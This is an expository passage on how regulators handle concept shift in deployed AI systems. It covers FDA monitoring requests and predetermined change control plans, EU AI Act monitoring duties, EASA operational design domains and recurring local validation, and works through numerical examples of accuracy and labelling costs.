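On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) explains that manufacturers test many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can help to set a baseline but are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The FDA also asked what should trigger a more intensive evaluation, which is the right question to ask about concept shift.

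The request is less precise about what has to be detected. It treats data drift, concept drift and model drift as names for the same thing, and its example of a strategy is "detecting changes in input and output". In the flipped world, a company could follow that example and detect no change. The request also asks about clinical outcomes, which could supply the missing labels.

The FDA has not yet turned the answers into requirements. In draft guidance from January 2025, it already advised that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

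In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is not guidance and does not change policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the paper raises the possibility that the FDA might accept more uncertainty at approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has offered such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

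Monitoring can include repeating benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for drift. These methods differ greatly in what they can detect. A benchmark reuses the same data and answers, so an unchanged model will get about the same score every year, whatever has happened in the clinic. Repeating the benchmark is worthwhile for a device built on another company's language model, which may change without the device maker's knowledge, but it can't reveal a shift in the patients or the labels. Clinicians who review recent cases supply new labels, so their review can reveal both kinds of shift.

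In December 2026 ECRI (2026), a health care safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on dashboards. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so the results will not be available soon. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices. The project's ability to detect concept shift in any of them will depend on whether the hospitals contribute confirmed diagnoses or only the software's inputs and outputs.

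### Approving an update in advance

A manufacturer that finds a shift will often want to retrain its model, and retraining changes the device. To avoid a new submission for every update, it can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the current guidance, which dates from August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is the previous version. A plan has three parts:

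1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on images from new scanners.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results it must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

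The FDA thus approves a procedure instead of a finished model. Suppose a plan allows retraining for new scanners if the updated model finds at least 90% of tumours in a fresh set of labelled scans. If it finds 93% and meets the plan's other conditions, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. If it finds 88%, the old model stays in use. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules and may need a new submission.

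This works well for shifts that someone can foresee, such as a new scanner, because the manufacturer knows it's coming and can collect scans from it. A new disease or a revised definition of an old one is harder to write into a plan years ahead. The plan also authorises updates but may not require any. If P(Y|X) changes while the inputs look the same, the manufacturer may have permission to retrain but see no reason to. A careful manufacturer can put a trigger in the protocol, such as a fall in accuracy on a monthly sample of confirmed diagnoses. The plan then responds to concept shift, because the sample provides new labels.

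An update can also harm patients for whom the old model worked. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, give the example of a model trained at Hospital A and then updated with data from Hospital B's new scanners. Even if P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals, the new model may do worse on Hospital A's patients. In the running example, suppose an update raises accuracy on type B from 70% to 85% but lowers it on type A from 98% to 95%. Overall accuracy rises from 84% to 90% where the two types are equally common, but falls from 95.2% to 94% on the original mix.

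Requiring every update to do at least as well as the old model on the original test set protects the original population under covariate shift, but it blocks the right update under concept shift. In the flipped world, a model that had learned the new labels perfectly would score 82% on the old test set, because 18% of the labels there are out of date. The old model would still score 95.2% and would stay in use. A plan therefore has to specify who will check the labels in the reference set, and when.

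### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, puts more weight on monitoring. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 72 requires the provider (normally the company that develops the system) to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. The purpose is to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include an appropriate level of accuracy (Article 15). If concept shift makes a system too inaccurate, the provider has to correct, withdraw or disable it, even if nobody has changed the software.

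But the Act requires a new conformity assessment, its equivalent of a new approval, only after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change to the system that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A change in the world outside the system doesn't qualify. Changes to a continuously learning system don't qualify either if the provider set them out in advance, as with the American plans.

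This gives providers an incentive to leave a deteriorating model alone, because doing so is not a modification, while retraining may require a new assessment. The duty to monitor and correct is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if the provider finds out about the errors. Article 72 requires providers to collect "relevant data" on performance but doesn't specifically require labels from deployment. A provider could collect millions of inputs and predictions without learning that the right answers had changed.

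Under the Act, certificates from outside assessors also expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and renewal requires a reassessment. However, providers assess most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act themselves, without such a certificate.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses on the Act's own list, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

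### Stated operating conditions in aviation

Aviation regulators grant approval only for stated conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies this idea to machine learning in its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. The applicant defines an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which the model is meant to work. For a camera system that locates runways, these might include daylight, a minimum visibility and a range of approach angles. The applicant must show that the training and test data cover and represent this domain, and the system should check in flight whether its inputs remain within it.

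A certificate of this kind is less misleading than one that names no conditions. If the camera system's domain excludes snow, the crew can know that the test results don't apply in snow. The developer can also use the domain as a list of conditions to test, which helps with gaps in the source data. However, a list of permitted ranges doesn't limit the mix of cases within them. In the running example, both types would be inside the domain, and accuracy would still fall from 95.2% to 84% when type B became common.

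Checking that inputs stay inside the domain's boundary does not detect concept shift. Suppose a model predicts how fast an aircraft will climb from its type, weight and route, and an airline then adopts a slower, fuel-saving climb. Every input is still inside the domain, but the correct predictions have changed. The developer could make the climb procedure one of the domain's conditions, so that changing the procedure ends the approval, but someone would have to think of including it, and someone at the airline would have to report the change. EASA's guidance also calls for a continuing safety assessment using data recorded in operation. This could catch the error, because radar soon shows how fast each aircraft climbed. In medicine, labels seldom arrive as quickly or as reliably.

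### One approval or repeated local tests

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose a different arrangement in their 2023 article, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. Good results at other hospitals don't establish that a model will work at this one, or that it will keep working. They want each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it and to repeat the test regularly afterwards. Because the tests are scheduled, no one has to notice a shift before the model is reassessed.

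With current labels, such a test would easily catch the concept shift in the running example. The binomial test in the experiments of Priye and colleagues allows at most 11 errors in 179 cases to certify an error rate of at most 10%, and in the flipped world the model would make about 40. The test would still come late for some patients. If the labels changed just after a quarterly test, a model that handles 1,000 cases a day would make about 15,600 extra errors before the next one. If the reviewers kept using the old definition of the disease, they would miss the change.

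The argument for approving a model only once is largely that repeated testing requires so many labelled cases. One certificate with that test takes 179, so testing a single product quarterly at 100 hospitals would take 71,600 a year. A model with a true error rate of 5% also fails the test about one time in five, so around 80 of those 400 tests would wrongly withhold a certificate from such a model. Testing for rare diseases requires examining even more people. To measure how many ill patients the model misses, a hospital needs 179 ill patients, which at a prevalence of 1% means examining about 17,900 people. A clinic that sees 50 patients a day would take about a year to do so.

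A single approval is also clearer, because the manufacturer knows what it must prove and the hospital knows what it may buy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable, because delaying a tool that works also harms patients. Results from a common test set are also easier to compare. The first version of Epic's sepsis model scored very differently from one hospital to another, so a buyer can't rank two products that different hospitals have tested on their own patients.

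These are good reasons to keep a common test before approval, but weaker reasons to rely on it alone, because it can't measure what a local test measures. Hospitals also need to decide in advance what they will do about a bad result. At a conference in November 2026, ECRI's Marcus Schabacker similarly advised buyers to work out how they would notice a failure and who has the authority to switch the device off, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

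Hospitals could each label fewer cases if they pooled their labels. If a new disease definition flipped the labels everywhere at once, two randomly chosen cases from each of 100 hospitals would be enough to detect the rise in error rate from 4.8% to 22%. Pooling would help little if the labels flipped at only one of the 100, because the pooled error rate would rise to just under 5%. That hospital could detect the change only from its own cases.
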